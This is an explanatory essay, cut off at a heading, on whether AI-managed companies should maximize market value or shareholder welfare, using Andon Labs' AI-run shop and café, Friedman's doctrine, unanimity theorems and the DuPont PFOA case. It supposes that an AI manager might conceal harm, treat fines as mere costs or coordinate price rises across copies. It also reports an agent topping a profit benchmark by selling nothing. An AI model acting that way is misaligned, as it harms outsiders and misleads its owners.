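# Should AI-run organizations maximize market value or shareholder welfare?

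## What the question is and which organizations it concerns

A company's objective is the standard its managers use to choose between plans. Economists and lawyers have argued for decades about whether that standard should be the company's monetary value, the wider welfare of its owners, or the interests of everyone it affects. They nearly always assumed that the managers were human. In 2026, a few small businesses opened with an AI system making most of the day-to-day decisions. Whoever sets up such a business has to tell the system what to aim for.

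A simple example with made-up round numbers shows the disagreement. A company can follow a clean plan and earn 100, or follow a dirty plan and earn 150 while doing 60 of damage to outsiders. The dirty plan might be a factory saving money by letting its waste run into a river, where it ruins the catch of people who fish downstream. Economists call this damage an externality, which is a cost (or sometimes a benefit) that falls on people outside a transaction and that nobody charges to those who cause it. The social surplus is profit minus the damage to outsiders.

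| | Profit | Damage to outsiders | Social surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean plan | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Dirty plan | 150 | 60 | 90 |

The dirty plan leaves the company 50 better off and everyone taken together 10 worse off.

Market value is the total price of a company's shares. It is roughly the profit that investors expect to receive, discounted because money later is worth less than money now. A manager who maximizes it compares 150 with 100. The 60 matters only to the extent that it reduces the company's profit through fines, lawsuits or lost sales, and in the example it doesn't.

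Shareholder welfare is how well the company serves everything its owners care about, including their moral and social concerns as well as their money. To maximize it, the manager has to know whether the owners would still want the extra 50 if they knew about the river. The manager can't tell this from the table, which leaves out how much the owners mind harm to other people.

A stakeholder is anyone affected by what the company does, including workers, customers, suppliers and neighbours as well as owners. A manager who serves stakeholder welfare has to work out how each plan affects each group. If a dollar counts the same whoever gains or loses it, the comparison is 100 against 90, but the stakeholder view also allows weighing the groups differently.

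### Owners, directors and managers

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It entitles its holder to part of any profit the company pays out, to part of anything left after the company closes and pays its debts, and usually to a vote. The holder can also sell it, but owning it gives no right to manage the company. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. The chief executive and other managers handle everything else.

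When a bakery's only owner also runs it, one person holds all these roles and can decide about the river privately. A company with a hundred thousand shareholders cannot poll them about each price and each hire, and its board cannot write a contract that covers every situation a manager will meet. So managers need a general standard for the cases nobody foresaw, and directors need one for judging what the managers did.

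### How much of the running an AI can do

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with little direct supervision. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, illustrates the ambition for such agents with a task that the technologist Mustafa Suleyman proposed in 2023, which was to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The survey also describes OpenAI's five-stage scale for its own progress. The third stage is agents that can act for a user over several days, and the fifth is systems that can do the work of a whole organization.

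Companies can hand over more or less of their management to AI. At the low end, the AI is an adviser that analyses, drafts and recommends, while a human manager decides and answers for the decision. Most companies that use AI in management are probably near this end, and they are not AI-run in any useful sense.

At a more advanced stage, an AI agent runs the business under a human board. It sets prices, orders stock and picks staff, while humans own the company and can rewrite the agent's instructions or switch it off. AI managers are agents that make decisions a human manager would otherwise make. An organization counts as AI-run once AI managers make most of its operating decisions.

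In the most extreme case, no human owns the organization, and the AI controls the assets for itself. There are then no human shareholders whose welfare it could maximize, and increasing market value no longer serves its usual purpose of making owners richer. Whether the law would let an AI direct a company is a separate matter. All the AI-run businesses that exist so far have humans behind them.

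### Andon Labs' shop and café

The best-documented cases come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup with about ten employees that studies AI safety by putting agents in charge of real businesses. *Andon Labs*, its profile at the startup investor Y Combinator, gives the company's goal as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". The company began with a simulated vending machine business and then put a real machine in the offices of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's own account, the first agent gave goods away and turned down good deals, but by the end of 2025 the best models could run the machine at a profit.

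Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026, is a harder case. Andon Labs had signed a three-year lease and left an agent named Luna, which runs on a Claude model, to "do whatever it wanted with it", according to the launch post quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna received $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and one instruction, to open a store and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* (Schäfer) adds that Luna is prompted to work proactively around the clock and make its own decisions, and that Luna and its subordinate agents have access to the bank account, the books, email and the security cameras.

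The shop loses money. After about four months, just under $62,000 of the $100,000 remained. Schäfer, drawing on a report in *Der Spiegel*, puts revenue at about $25,000 from 800 items and the AI's computing bill at about $26,000, so the manager cost more than the shop took in, even before rent and stock. Some of the trouble was bad shopkeeping. Luna offered a history of the atomic bomb for $48, though a label gave its regular price as $25. Luna also decided against price tags, so that customers would have to phone it and ask, but the staff overrode it and tagged the goods.

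In August Luna dismissed a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee, but its own account describes a less dramatic event. The staff handbook, which Luna had written, required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal after that. Luna then lost the handbook from its memory, and for months it gave warnings and arranged extra training without taking contractual action. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Humans at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. In a post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs calls the dismissal "a single event and admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". Luna then quickly recommended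 a replacement who had missed the first interview, according to Barmann's *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (2026).

In a post on the shop's website, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and to take questions to "the Board" when tools break or the strategy is unclear. Humans have more control than that suggests. They signed the lease, and Andon Labs is the legal employer of the staff, whose pay is guaranteed. Its people also still approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’*. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), that it was "almost like I'm running the store", alongside an AI with a checklist. The clerk sometimes ignores Luna's requests to avoid leaving the sales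 floor empty. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, and the price-tag episode fits the clerk's account better. Still, the choices of what to sell, at what price and with which staff came mostly from Luna, which is enough to put the shop in the middle of the range, under human owners who step in.

The Stockholm café works much the same way. It opened in mid-April 2026, managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Andon Labs gave Mona the lease, some starting capital and the mission of running the café profitably (The Express Tribune, 2026). When the café needed a barista, Mona posted the listing, screened the résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offer (Fortune, 2026). Daily Sabah reported early on that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, though much of the spending went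 to one-time setup costs. Both the shop and the café were still losing money in September.

Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Those mistakes cost Andon Labs money. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objected instead to the burden on people outside the experiment, who had to deal with the agent's "EMERGENCY" emails and a sketch it produced for a police permit. These burdens are externalities in the strict sense, though tiny ones. The screen in the café shows its revenue and balance, but not the time that officials and suppliers lose.

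### From one shop to a platform

In September 2026 Andon Labs released Pion, the software behind these businesses, as a research preview with a waiting list. Pion lets people hand an existing company or a new idea to persistent agents with email, a phone, banking, a browser and a secure computing environment. The company says it wants to run experiments in many more trades than it could manage alone. According to technews's summary, Andon Labs concedes that large numbers of unattended businesses could lead to more accidents and argues that strong automatic monitoring has to come first.

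In July, Gil (2026) reported in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* that the startup Skyfall AI planned to spend up to $1 million on a small software or e-commerce business. Its AI would take over pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and human involvement would shrink over time.

The newest results come from a contest on Pion. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on November 30, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and products that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money. The figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to 12 sales. Claude's businesses made 11 of them and lost an average of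 about $203 each. Gemini's made one and lost an average of about $256 each. Astra's sold nothing and lost an average of $89 each, but Astra took first place because the ranking was based on average profit.

Many human founders would also have been losing money after only 77 hours. The ranking is still instructive, because the surest way to a good profit figure over so short a period is to spend little, and no investor would have wanted a company that spent little and sold nothing.

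### What changes when the manager is a machine

An owner who hires a human manager can leave part of the objective unstated. The manager's conscience, concern for reputation, fear of prosecution and sense of what decent people in the trade do will fill in the rest. This doesn't always work, but owners rely on it. With an AI manager, somebody has to write the objective down. An AI that takes "make a profit" literally will choose a polluting plan if it earns more. An owner who would rather have a cleaner plan has to say so, and probably has to state how much damage is too much for a given amount of money. Few owners of human-run companies have ever had to do this.

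The agent's behavior also depends on more than its written instructions. Luna's brief to make a profit did not call for months of patience with a worker who left the shop closed for hours. That leniency presumably came mainly from how Anthropic trained the underlying model, and partly from the loss of the handbook. Hadfield and Koh compare the problem to the incomplete contract between an employer and an employee. Designers cannot specify a reward for every situation, so with AI agents "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". At least two parties therefore shape an AI manager's objective, the owner who writes the prompt and the developer who trains the model, and they may want different things.

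A bad instruction can also spread through copies of an AI manager. Human managers differ, which limits the harm from any one bad rule. Suppose a thousand companies face the choice in the table, all under human managers with orders to make money, and half of the managers refuse to poison the river. The damage is 30,000. If copies of one AI manager ran all thousand companies, with the same orders and no objection to poisoning the river, the damage would be 60,000. Hadfield and Koh point out that a firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all its others, and a platform such as Pion could do the same across firms. They also note that AI shoppers' mistakes leave prices undistorted only if markets are large and the mistakes are unbiased and independent of one another. Copies of one manager do not make independent mistakes. Copying also makes bad instructions easier to fix, since one better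 sentence in a shared prompt would reach all thousand companies at once.

Finally, an agent may follow its instruction literally, and more thoroughly than any person would. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Luna, by contrast, has so far been too soft and forgetful to pursue profit rigorously, and its shop still gets price tags wrong, so it is poor evidence for a theory of ruthless AI managers. But Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, does not expect the softness to last. In remarks to *Inc.* that Barmann quotes, Petersson said developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals". The more they succeed, the more the owner's choice of goal will matter.

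## Friedman's argument for profit

The best-known argument for running companies for profit comes from the economist Milton Friedman's essay *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), published in *The New York Times Magazine*. Business leaders at the time often said that companies had a "social responsibility" to provide jobs, end discrimination and avoid pollution. Friedman replied that only people can have responsibilities. He therefore asked what the people who run a company owe, and to whom.

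### The steps of the argument

Friedman starts from the claim that an executive is an employee of the company's owners and must run the business "in accordance with their desires". He says owners will generally want to make as much money as possible while obeying the law and "ethical custom". He allows for exceptions such as a hospital or a school, whose founders want it to provide a service. Its manager should aim at that instead of profit.

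Friedman argues that an executive who pursues social goals at the company's expense is spending other people's money. His examples are holding prices down to help fight inflation, cutting pollution by more than the law or the company's interest requires, and hiring the hard-to-employ over better-qualified applicants. Shareholders pay for such choices through lower returns, customers through higher prices, or workers through lower wages. Friedman compares this to a tax. Constitutions, parliaments and courts control how governments tax and spend, but nobody gave the executive a mandate to do either. The executive will probably also spend the money badly, since knowing how to make and sell a product doesn't make someone an expert on inflation.

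In Friedman's view, people remain free to do good at their own expense. Executives can give away their salaries or refuse to work for a company they object to, and shareholders can give away their dividends. A sole owner can even accept a lower profit for a good cause, because the owner bears most of the cost. Friedman leaves it to government to tax and spend for purposes such as controlling pollution. He says that people who find politics too slow have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and now want to get their way undemocratically.

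Friedman himself says that an executive is imposing a tax only if the money is spent differently than the people who paid it would have spent it. Suppose all the owners of the factory by the river would give up the extra 50 to spare the fishermen. Then the manager isn't taxing any of them by picking the clean plan, and would be going against their wishes by picking the dirty one.

Friedman ends with a narrower rule, taken from his earlier book *Capitalism and Freedom*. The only social responsibility of business is to increase its profits within "the rules of the game", meaning open competition "without deception or fraud". This rule leaves out the owners' wishes, and following those wishes is the same as increasing profits only if the owners want nothing but money, or if they can get whatever else they want just as cheaply on their own. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not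 Market Value*, the economists Hart and Zingales (2017) accept that managers should serve the owners' wishes, and for that reason reject profit as a general rule.

### Whether owners can repair the damage

Suppose the owners care about the river, but the manager follows the dirty plan anyway and pays them the profit of 150. If they can clean the water and restock the fish for 40, they keep 110, which is more than the 100 they would have received under the clean plan, and the fishermen lose nothing. If the repair costs 60, they keep only 90 and would have done better with the clean plan. The break-even cost is 50, the profit the company gives up by staying clean.

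Harm is separable when owners can undo it on their own for no more than it would have cost the company to avoid it, which here means a repair cost of at most 50. Compensating the fishermen in full doesn't make the harm separable, because it costs 60 and leaves the owners with 90. If the repair costs 55, it is still worth doing once the waste is in the river, since it prevents 60 of damage, but not dumping the waste would have cost less.

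Friedman's argument is strongest for charitable giving. A dollar given to charity is worth the same whether a company or a person gives it, as a ProMarket (University of Chicago) article about the Hart and Zingales paper explains. Generous shareholders therefore lose nothing if a company pays larger dividends instead of donating. But Friedman mentions an exception. If companies can deduct gifts from their taxable profit, shareholders may be able to give more through the company than by themselves. With a corporate tax rate of 20%, for example, a company could give away $100 of profit, or pay $20 in tax and leave its shareholders $80 to give.

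Dangerous products are much harder to separate from the money they earn. Hart and Zingales use the example of Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings. Shareholders horrified by this could spend their dividends on campaigns for gun control, but not selling the magazines may well be a more efficient way to prevent deaths, and no donation can undo a killing. Hart and Zingales also point out that Friedman's separation requires owners to be able to reverse whatever the company did, and they doubt that drilling for oil, for example, can always be reversed. Carbon dioxide is an intermediate case. Removing a tonne of it anywhere makes up for a tonne emitted elsewhere, so whether owners can undo a company's emissions depends largely on the price of removal.

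The test also assumes that the owners will pay. Suppose the figures are in millions of dollars and 100,000 people own equal stakes. Under the dirty plan, each owner receives $1,500 instead of $1,000 and owes $400 towards the repair. One owner's $400 makes almost no difference to the river, so many may keep it, and the river may stay dirty even though the repair costs less than the extra profit. The company could avoid this problem by paying for the repair itself and distributing the remaining $110 million, but a manager with orders to maximize profit wouldn't do that.

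The remaining option is for government to charge the company for the damage. If it charged the full 60, the dirty plan would earn 90 and a manager who cared only about profit would choose the clean one. Any charge above 50 would have the same effect. Friedman's division of labor works well where the law does this reliably, but Hart and Zingales doubt that the law often does. Some aims, such as treating workers with dignity, are hard to write into a regulation, and in the United States the Supreme Court has limited what lawmakers can do about guns and corporate political spending. The people harmed may also live in another country and have no vote where the company operates. Friedman's complaint about undemocratic methods doesn't answer these points. It applies to managers who impose their own causes on unwilling owners, but not to owners who turn down a profit that the law would let them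 take.

### When shareholders would all choose profit

Owners may disagree. Friedman objected to shareholders who press a company to take up social causes, as campaigners were then doing at General Motors. If they succeed, he argued, the other shareholders pay for a cause they did not choose. He held that markets rest on unanimity, since nobody has to join a deal that doesn't benefit them, while in politics the losing side has to conform. A shareholder vote about the river looks more like politics. This problem would not arise if every shareholder wanted the company to maximize its market value, and economists have tried to work out when they would.

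Economists began with owners who differ only in when they want their money. Fisher (1930), in *The Theory of Interest*, imagines a landowner who can farm, plant a forest or dig a mine. Farming brings in $450 a year forever. The mine brings in $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year until it runs out after ten years. The forest brings in nothing for the first two years and $500 a year from the fifth year on. At an interest rate of 5%, the farm's income is worth $9,000 today, the forest's $8,820 and the mine's $9,110.

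Even an owner who wants the farm's steady income does better with the mine. The owner can lend out most of the mine's early proceeds and live on $455.50 a year forever, $5.50 more than farming pays. An owner who is happy to wait can lend more at the start and later draw $516 a year, compared with $500 from the forest. Both should choose the mine, so a manager working for them needs to know only which plan has the highest present value and can leave them to arrange their own spending. Economists call this Fisher separation. It requires that people can foresee the income from each plan and can borrow and lend freely at the same rate. Fisher recognized that someone shut out of the loan market might do better with a different plan.

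Uncertainty makes agreement harder. Economists call markets complete when people can buy or sell a payment for every possible turn of events, such as $100 if there is a drought next summer. Every plan then has a market price. If the company is also too small for its decisions to affect prices, a more valuable plan lets each owner buy more of whatever they want. Real markets are far from complete. If no other investment paid well in a drought, a farmer who owned shares in the company might prefer a plan that did, even if another plan would raise the share price more.

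*On the Theory of the Firm in an Economy with Incomplete Markets* (Ekern and Wilson, 1974) showed that shareholders can still agree. They agree on whether a decision is desirable if it doesn't change the set of risks and returns available to investors across the economy, a condition economists call spanning. The farmer can then get drought protection from other shares and doesn't need it from this company. Shareholders also agree if they care only about the average return on their investments and how much those returns vary.

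Grossman and Stiglitz (1977), in *On Value Maximization and Alternative Objectives of the Firm*, found that this agreement can break down once people trade their shares. A shareholder who is about to sell cares about the price, while one who means to stay cares more about what the shares will pay. Spanning makes shareholders agree about the payments, but not about how much the payments matter compared with the price. Grossman and Stiglitz restored agreement by adding a condition they called competitivity, which requires shareholders to believe that a company producing 10% more in all circumstances would be worth 10% more, so that its growth would not lower the price investors pay for that kind of risk. With both spanning and competitivity, every shareholder wants the highest net market value, which is the value of the shares minus what the owners have to put in.

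Grossman and Stiglitz doubted that real shareholders want this. They pointed to closed-end funds, which are companies that hold other companies' shares. A fund's own shares usually sold for much less than its holdings were worth, so its manager could have made the shareholders richer by selling everything and handing out the cash. Since this didn't happen, Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that the shareholders did not want the fund to maximize its value. The inference is shaky, because managers who earn fees from a fund have good reason to keep it going whatever its shareholders want.

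Hart (1979), in *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies*, then reached a similar result without spanning. Oliver Hart, who co-wrote the case against market value with Zingales nearly forty years later, proved that shareholders will want the highest net market value if each company is negligible relative to the whole economy, though they may still disagree about which plan would achieve it. Zierhut and Hara (2025) survey fifty years of this work in *Shareholder Unanimity* and find that Hart's theorem depends on strong assumptions, including that each production plan leads to only one possible set of market prices and trades. They also reject the old belief that complete markets are enough to make shareholders agree, because a change in production can alter the prices of what shareholders buy as well as their income. When some plans have no market price, profit has no definite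 meaning, and a manager has to know how the owners value each plan.

### Shareholders who buy what the company sells

Shareholders have a simple reason to disagree when their company has market power. For example, an island might have 100 households and one ferry. Each household makes 10 crossings a month at $5, which just covers the cost. If the ferry company raises the fare to $8 and each household cuts back to 8 crossings, the company makes $3 on each of 800 crossings, a monthly profit of $2,400.

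Each household pays $24 more for the crossings it still makes. It also loses about $3 worth of benefit from the two it gives up, so the higher fare costs it $27. If every household owns one of the company's 100 shares, each gets $24 back in profit and ends up $3 worse off. All the shareholders would vote against the fare that maximizes the value of their company. But a household with two shares gains $21, and a shareholder on the mainland who never takes the ferry gains $24 a share, so they would vote for it.

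The economist Joseph Farrell studied such owner-customers in 1985. Shareholders can vote to bring prices down to the competitive level, but *Inequality and market concentration, when shareholding is more skewed than consumption* (2019) points out that this argument assumes they are all alike. Real shareholdings are much less equal than spending, so large shareholders will often gain from high prices while small ones lose. Shareholders can also disagree about things other than prices. Grossman and Stiglitz imagine a car monopoly that must make all its cars either blue or pink. A shareholder who badly wants a pink car may vote for pink even though blue would sell better. Hart and Zingales add that a General Motors shareholder who also works there may want higher wages than would maximize profit. Azar and Vives (2018) conclude that a firm with market power has no simple objective that suits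 all its shareholders.

Even where the theorems hold, a manager can't use them to decide what to do about the river. The owners in these models care only about what they consume, so they might object to the waste if they fished downstream, but not because it ruined somebody else's catch. Their agreement also doesn't reflect the interests of people who own no shares. Zierhut and Hara stress that shareholder unanimity doesn't measure social welfare. The factory's owners could all agree on the dirty plan and leave society 10 worse off.

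### Friedman's premises with an AI manager

Friedman and the economists who proved these theorems had human managers in mind, so we can only infer how their arguments apply to AI managers. One reason for a strict profit rule does look weaker for AI. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* (2017) describes Friedman's rule as a way to protect companies from the self-interest of the people who run them. A human executive can spend the owners' money on a good cause and personally enjoy the gratitude. An AI manager has no salary or career, so owners have less reason to fear that it will use a broader objective as a pretext for enriching itself.

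Friedman's complaint about unauthorized taxes could also apply to the company that trained the AI. A human executive with scruples can give away some salary or resign. An AI manager normally has no money of its own, so when it acts on a scruple that costs money, the owners pay. It got its moral habits largely from a developer whom the owners did not elect. If Luna's patience with its worker's lateness came from Anthropic's training, Andon Labs paid for it in lost sales. A developer could impose similar costs on every company that used its model.

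The comparison with a tax is imperfect, because owners can change models more easily than they can change governments. Friedman's rule also requires executives to follow ethical custom, so an AI manager that refuses to tell customers a profitable lie is doing what he asked of any executive. He would have grounds to object only to scruples that go beyond both ethical custom and what the owners want.

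Owners who want an AI manager to follow Friedman's rule have to put more than "profit" in its instructions. Suppose dumping the waste is illegal and the company is certain to pay a fine of 30. The dirty plan still earns 120 after the fine, more than the clean plan, so an AI that treats the fine as an ordinary cost will choose it. Friedman's rule forbids the dirty plan however small the fine is, so the instructions should require the AI to obey the law even when breaking it would earn more.

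Friedman's doubts about managers' competence apply less to AI. An AI manager may know far more about fish stocks or inflation than a typical factory manager, and it could estimate whether repairing the river would cost more than 50. That knowledge would help the owners decide but would not entitle the AI to decide for them.

AI managers could also undermine the condition in Hart's 1979 theorem that each company is negligible. If copies of one AI manager ran a thousand small companies and raised prices together, the companies would have market power as a group. Shareholders who were also customers could then lose more from the higher prices than they gained in profit.

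## What a share price records and what it misses

A company that ruins a river may have to pay for the damage. If investors expect it to pay, the share price falls when they learn of the plan to pollute, so a manager who cares only about market value has a reason to avoid polluting. Many economists think this works fairly well. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026), Shapira and Zingales cite a 2022 poll that asked leading financial economists whether maximizing profit creates significant harm to outsiders, and 47% said no while 30% said yes.

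### From the river to the share price

A share price depends on how much money investors expect from the company and on the return they demand for holding its shares. Harm to outsiders lowers the price only if it changes one of these.

Damage that a company does can lower its expected profit in several ways. A court may award damages or a regulator may impose a fine, and investors will subtract the likely payment. A tax on waste is a more certain cost. Customers who dislike the damage may buy elsewhere, and workers who dislike it may want higher wages to stay. If enough investors shun the shares, the others will also demand a higher return to hold them.

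In the factory example, let s be the fraction of the damage that the company expects to pay for in all these ways together. The dirty plan does 60 of damage, so it is worth 150 − 60s, while the clean plan is worth 100. A manager who maximizes market value chooses the clean plan only if s is greater than 5/6, or about 83%.

Doubt and delay both reduce s. If a court would award the fishermen the full 60 but they have an even chance of proving their case, s is 1/2. If the payment is also twenty years away and the interest rate is 5%, s falls to about 0.19.

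The threshold is as high as 5/6 only because staying clean costs this company 50. If it cost 6, the manager would choose the clean plan once s passed 1/10. But a manager who can lower s has less need to clean up. Lowering s by 1/10 is worth 6 to a company that follows the dirty plan, so it would be willing to spend up to 6 on lobbying or concealment to achieve that, even though the river would be no cleaner.

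### DuPont's decision in 1984

Shapira and Zingales worked out similar figures for a real decision. For six decades, the chemical company DuPont released PFOA, a toxic substance it used to make Teflon. By 1984 its executives knew that PFOA builds up in human blood and does not break down in the environment, and they had just learned that it was in the drinking water near their West Virginia plant. They could stop using PFOA, keep using it and burn the waste, or carry on as before. They chose the last option and doubled production.

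An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, a total of about $19 million in present value. Shapira and Zingales put the damage to health at $369 million, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people who lived nearest. DuPont eventually paid more than $1.1 billion in settlements, medical monitoring and fines, but nearly all of it came in 2005 or later. Discounted at 1984 interest rates, those payments were worth only about $100 million at the time of the decision.

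The incinerator would have cost about 5% of the damage it could prevent, so an s above about 0.05 would have justified it. Even if DuPont had been certain to pay, s would have been only about 0.27, and the chance of escaping detection made it very small. Shapira and Zingales calculate that a manager who cared only about shareholder value would not have built the incinerator unless the chance of detection was above 19%.

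Nobody knows what chance the executives had in mind, but Shapira and Zingales argue it was probably below 19%, because the case against DuPont depended on four unlikely events. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the case. DuPont's own lawyer had written frank emails that the plaintiffs obtained. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people exposed to a toxin, but not yet ill, claim the cost of medical monitoring. And the plaintiffs' lawyers spent settlement money on a health study of 65,000 people. If these events were independent and each had an even chance, all four would happen about 6% of the time.

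That argument probably understates the risk, since some other series of events could have exposed the company. A better reason to think the risk was low is that chemical companies were hiding a great deal. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered them a limited amnesty in 1991, they filed 11,000 reports about risks, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

DuPont's share price could not reflect harm that investors didn't know about, and the company worked to hide that harm. An in-house lawyer held workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail about PFOA. When DuPont's scientists asked for money to study its effects in 1991, the executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". An AI manager told to maximize market value would have the same reason to hide what it knew. Its messages and instructions might leave a fuller record than human conversations,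 but that would help the victims only if somebody kept it and a court could obtain it.

Larger samples also suggest that customers and workers do little to punish polluters. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) examined violations from 1980 to 2000 (478 of them, according to Mirova's summary). Share prices fell when the news came out, but only by about as much as the legal penalties would cost. If investors had also expected the companies to lose customers or pay higher wages, prices should have fallen further. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant loss from reputation. The average legal penalty had grown, but it had shrunk relative to the companies' market value. These studies cover only violations that came to light, so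 they leave out harm that is legal and companies that stayed clean because they feared a scandal.

### Charging for the damage or bargaining over it

The British economist Arthur Pigou proposed in the 1920s that governments should tax activities that harm outsiders. A tax equal to the damage sets s at 1. A smaller tax could be enough for this factory, but other factories have different costs. A factory that would lose 55 by going clean ought to do so, because the damage is 60, but it would lose less by paying a tax of 52. A factory that would lose 70 does better to pay a tax of 60 and keep polluting, and the 70 it saves is more than the harm it does. A government that sets the tax at 60 gets the right result in each case without knowing any factory's costs, but it has to measure the damage and be able to collect the tax.

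The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the two sides can sometimes solve the problem themselves. If the company has a legal right to dump its waste, the fishermen would pay up to 60 to stop it, and the company would accept anything over 50. If they offer 55, the clean plan is worth 155 to the company and the dirty plan still 150, so even a manager who cares only about market value chooses the clean plan. If the fishermen have a right to clean water instead, the company would have to buy their permission to dump, but it would pay at most 50 and they would want at least 60. The river therefore stays clean whichever side holds the right, which only determines who pays.

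This works only if the two sides gain more from the deal than they spend on finding each other, agreeing on terms and checking compliance. When the company has the right to dump, the total gain is just 10. If the figures are in thousands of dollars and there are 500 fishermen, each loses $120 from the pollution and the possible gain is $20 per fisherman. The time lost to an evening meeting could easily be worth more than that to each of them. If the fishermen had the right to clean water, the river would stay clean without any meeting.

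AI agents could make such deals much cheaper. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues note that agents may be able to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. An agent can also conduct many negotiations at once and continue them for months. Their examples are mostly about shopping, housing and jobs, but the same reasoning applies to the river. If dealing costs fell from $25 to $1 per fisherman, the total would fall from $12,500 to $500, leaving $9,500 for the two sides to share.

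Several obstacles would remain. Each fisherman gets the clean river whether or not they contribute, so a loyal agent might advise its owner to let the others pay. The company may insist it needs 58 when it would accept 50, while the fishermen pretend they would lose only 45, and faster negotiation doesn't reveal who is bluffing. Some victims may be too poor to pay what a clean river is worth to them. Others may not know anyone is harming them. DuPont's neighbours could not have bargained over a chemical they had never heard of, however good their agents were.

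AI agents could make agreement harder. Hadfield and Koh point out that people can gain by sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than they are. An AI's preferences are easier to adjust than it is to find a human with the right degree of stubbornness. But if the company and the fishermen each instruct their agents to accept no less than 6 of the 10 they could share, neither side gets anything. Agents can also create new externalities. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job seekers whose agents send employers so many tailored applications that the right candidate becomes harder to find. A small charge can sometimes fix this kind of problem. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, now lets site owners charge AI agents for reading their pages, and Shahidi and colleagues compare this to Pigou's tax.

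### When investors refuse to buy

Some investors sell their shares in polluting companies, which is called divestment, or never buy them. The sale takes no money from the company, because the buyer pays the seller. It can hurt the company only by lowering the share price. A lower price raises the company's cost of capital, which is the return it must offer investors, so fewer new projects are worth funding.

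*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models how green investors could persuade companies to clean up by refusing to hold polluters' shares. The remaining investors then have to hold more of each polluter's shares and bear more of its risk, so they pay less for them. A polluter reforms if winning back the green investors is worth more than the cost of cleaning up. With realistic numbers, green investors needed to control more than 20% of all funds before any polluter would reform, but at the time they controlled at most 10%.

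Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, find an even smaller effect, an increase in the cost of capital of 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. They estimate that socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of US stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. Large portfolios of clean and dirty shares rise and fall together, so other investors don't need much of a discount to buy the shares these investors avoid.

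If the factory earned 100 every year under the clean plan or 150 under the dirty one, and investors demanded a return of 8%, it would be worth 1,250 under the clean plan and 1,875 under the dirty one. Shunning by investors would have to raise the demanded return from 8% to 12% to make the dirty plan no more valuable than the clean one. That increase is about 900 times the effect that Berk and van Binsbergen calculate. They estimate that socially responsible investors would have to make up more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. They also found that share prices hardly moved when companies entered or left the index that the largest social index fund follows.

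The share price depends on the marginal investor, the one who thinks a share is worth exactly what it costs. For example, three groups of investors might value the dirty factory at 150, 130 and 90, depending on how much they care about the river. If the first group has enough money to buy all the shares, the factory is worth 150 and the other groups' disapproval has no effect. If the second group has to buy some shares too, the value falls to 130, which is still more than the 100 for the clean plan. The value falls to 90, making the clean plan more profitable for the owners, only if the third group also has to buy shares.

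Hart and Zingales observe that, in models like this, the price depends on the most prosocial shareholder, the one who would give up the most money to spare others harm. The other shareholders think their shares are worth more than the price. Maximizing market value would then make a company behave fairly well. Hart and Zingales consider this too optimistic, because many people who would vote against pollution will still pay full price for a polluter's shares if they had no part in the decision.

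Shunning polluters can also backfire. Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) found that companies reduce their carbon emissions when environmentally minded public pension funds own more of their shares. They found no sign that these funds made more proposals or voted against directors more often, and suggest that managers try to follow their shareholders' preferences even without such pressure. If so, a green fund that sells its shares may leave the company with owners who care less about emissions. According to Altiorem's summary of *Counterproductive sustainable investing*, polluting companies tend to pollute more when they are short of money, while clean companies hardly improve when financing gets cheaper. Raising a polluter's cost of capital could therefore lead it to pollute more.

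### Owners who hold both sides

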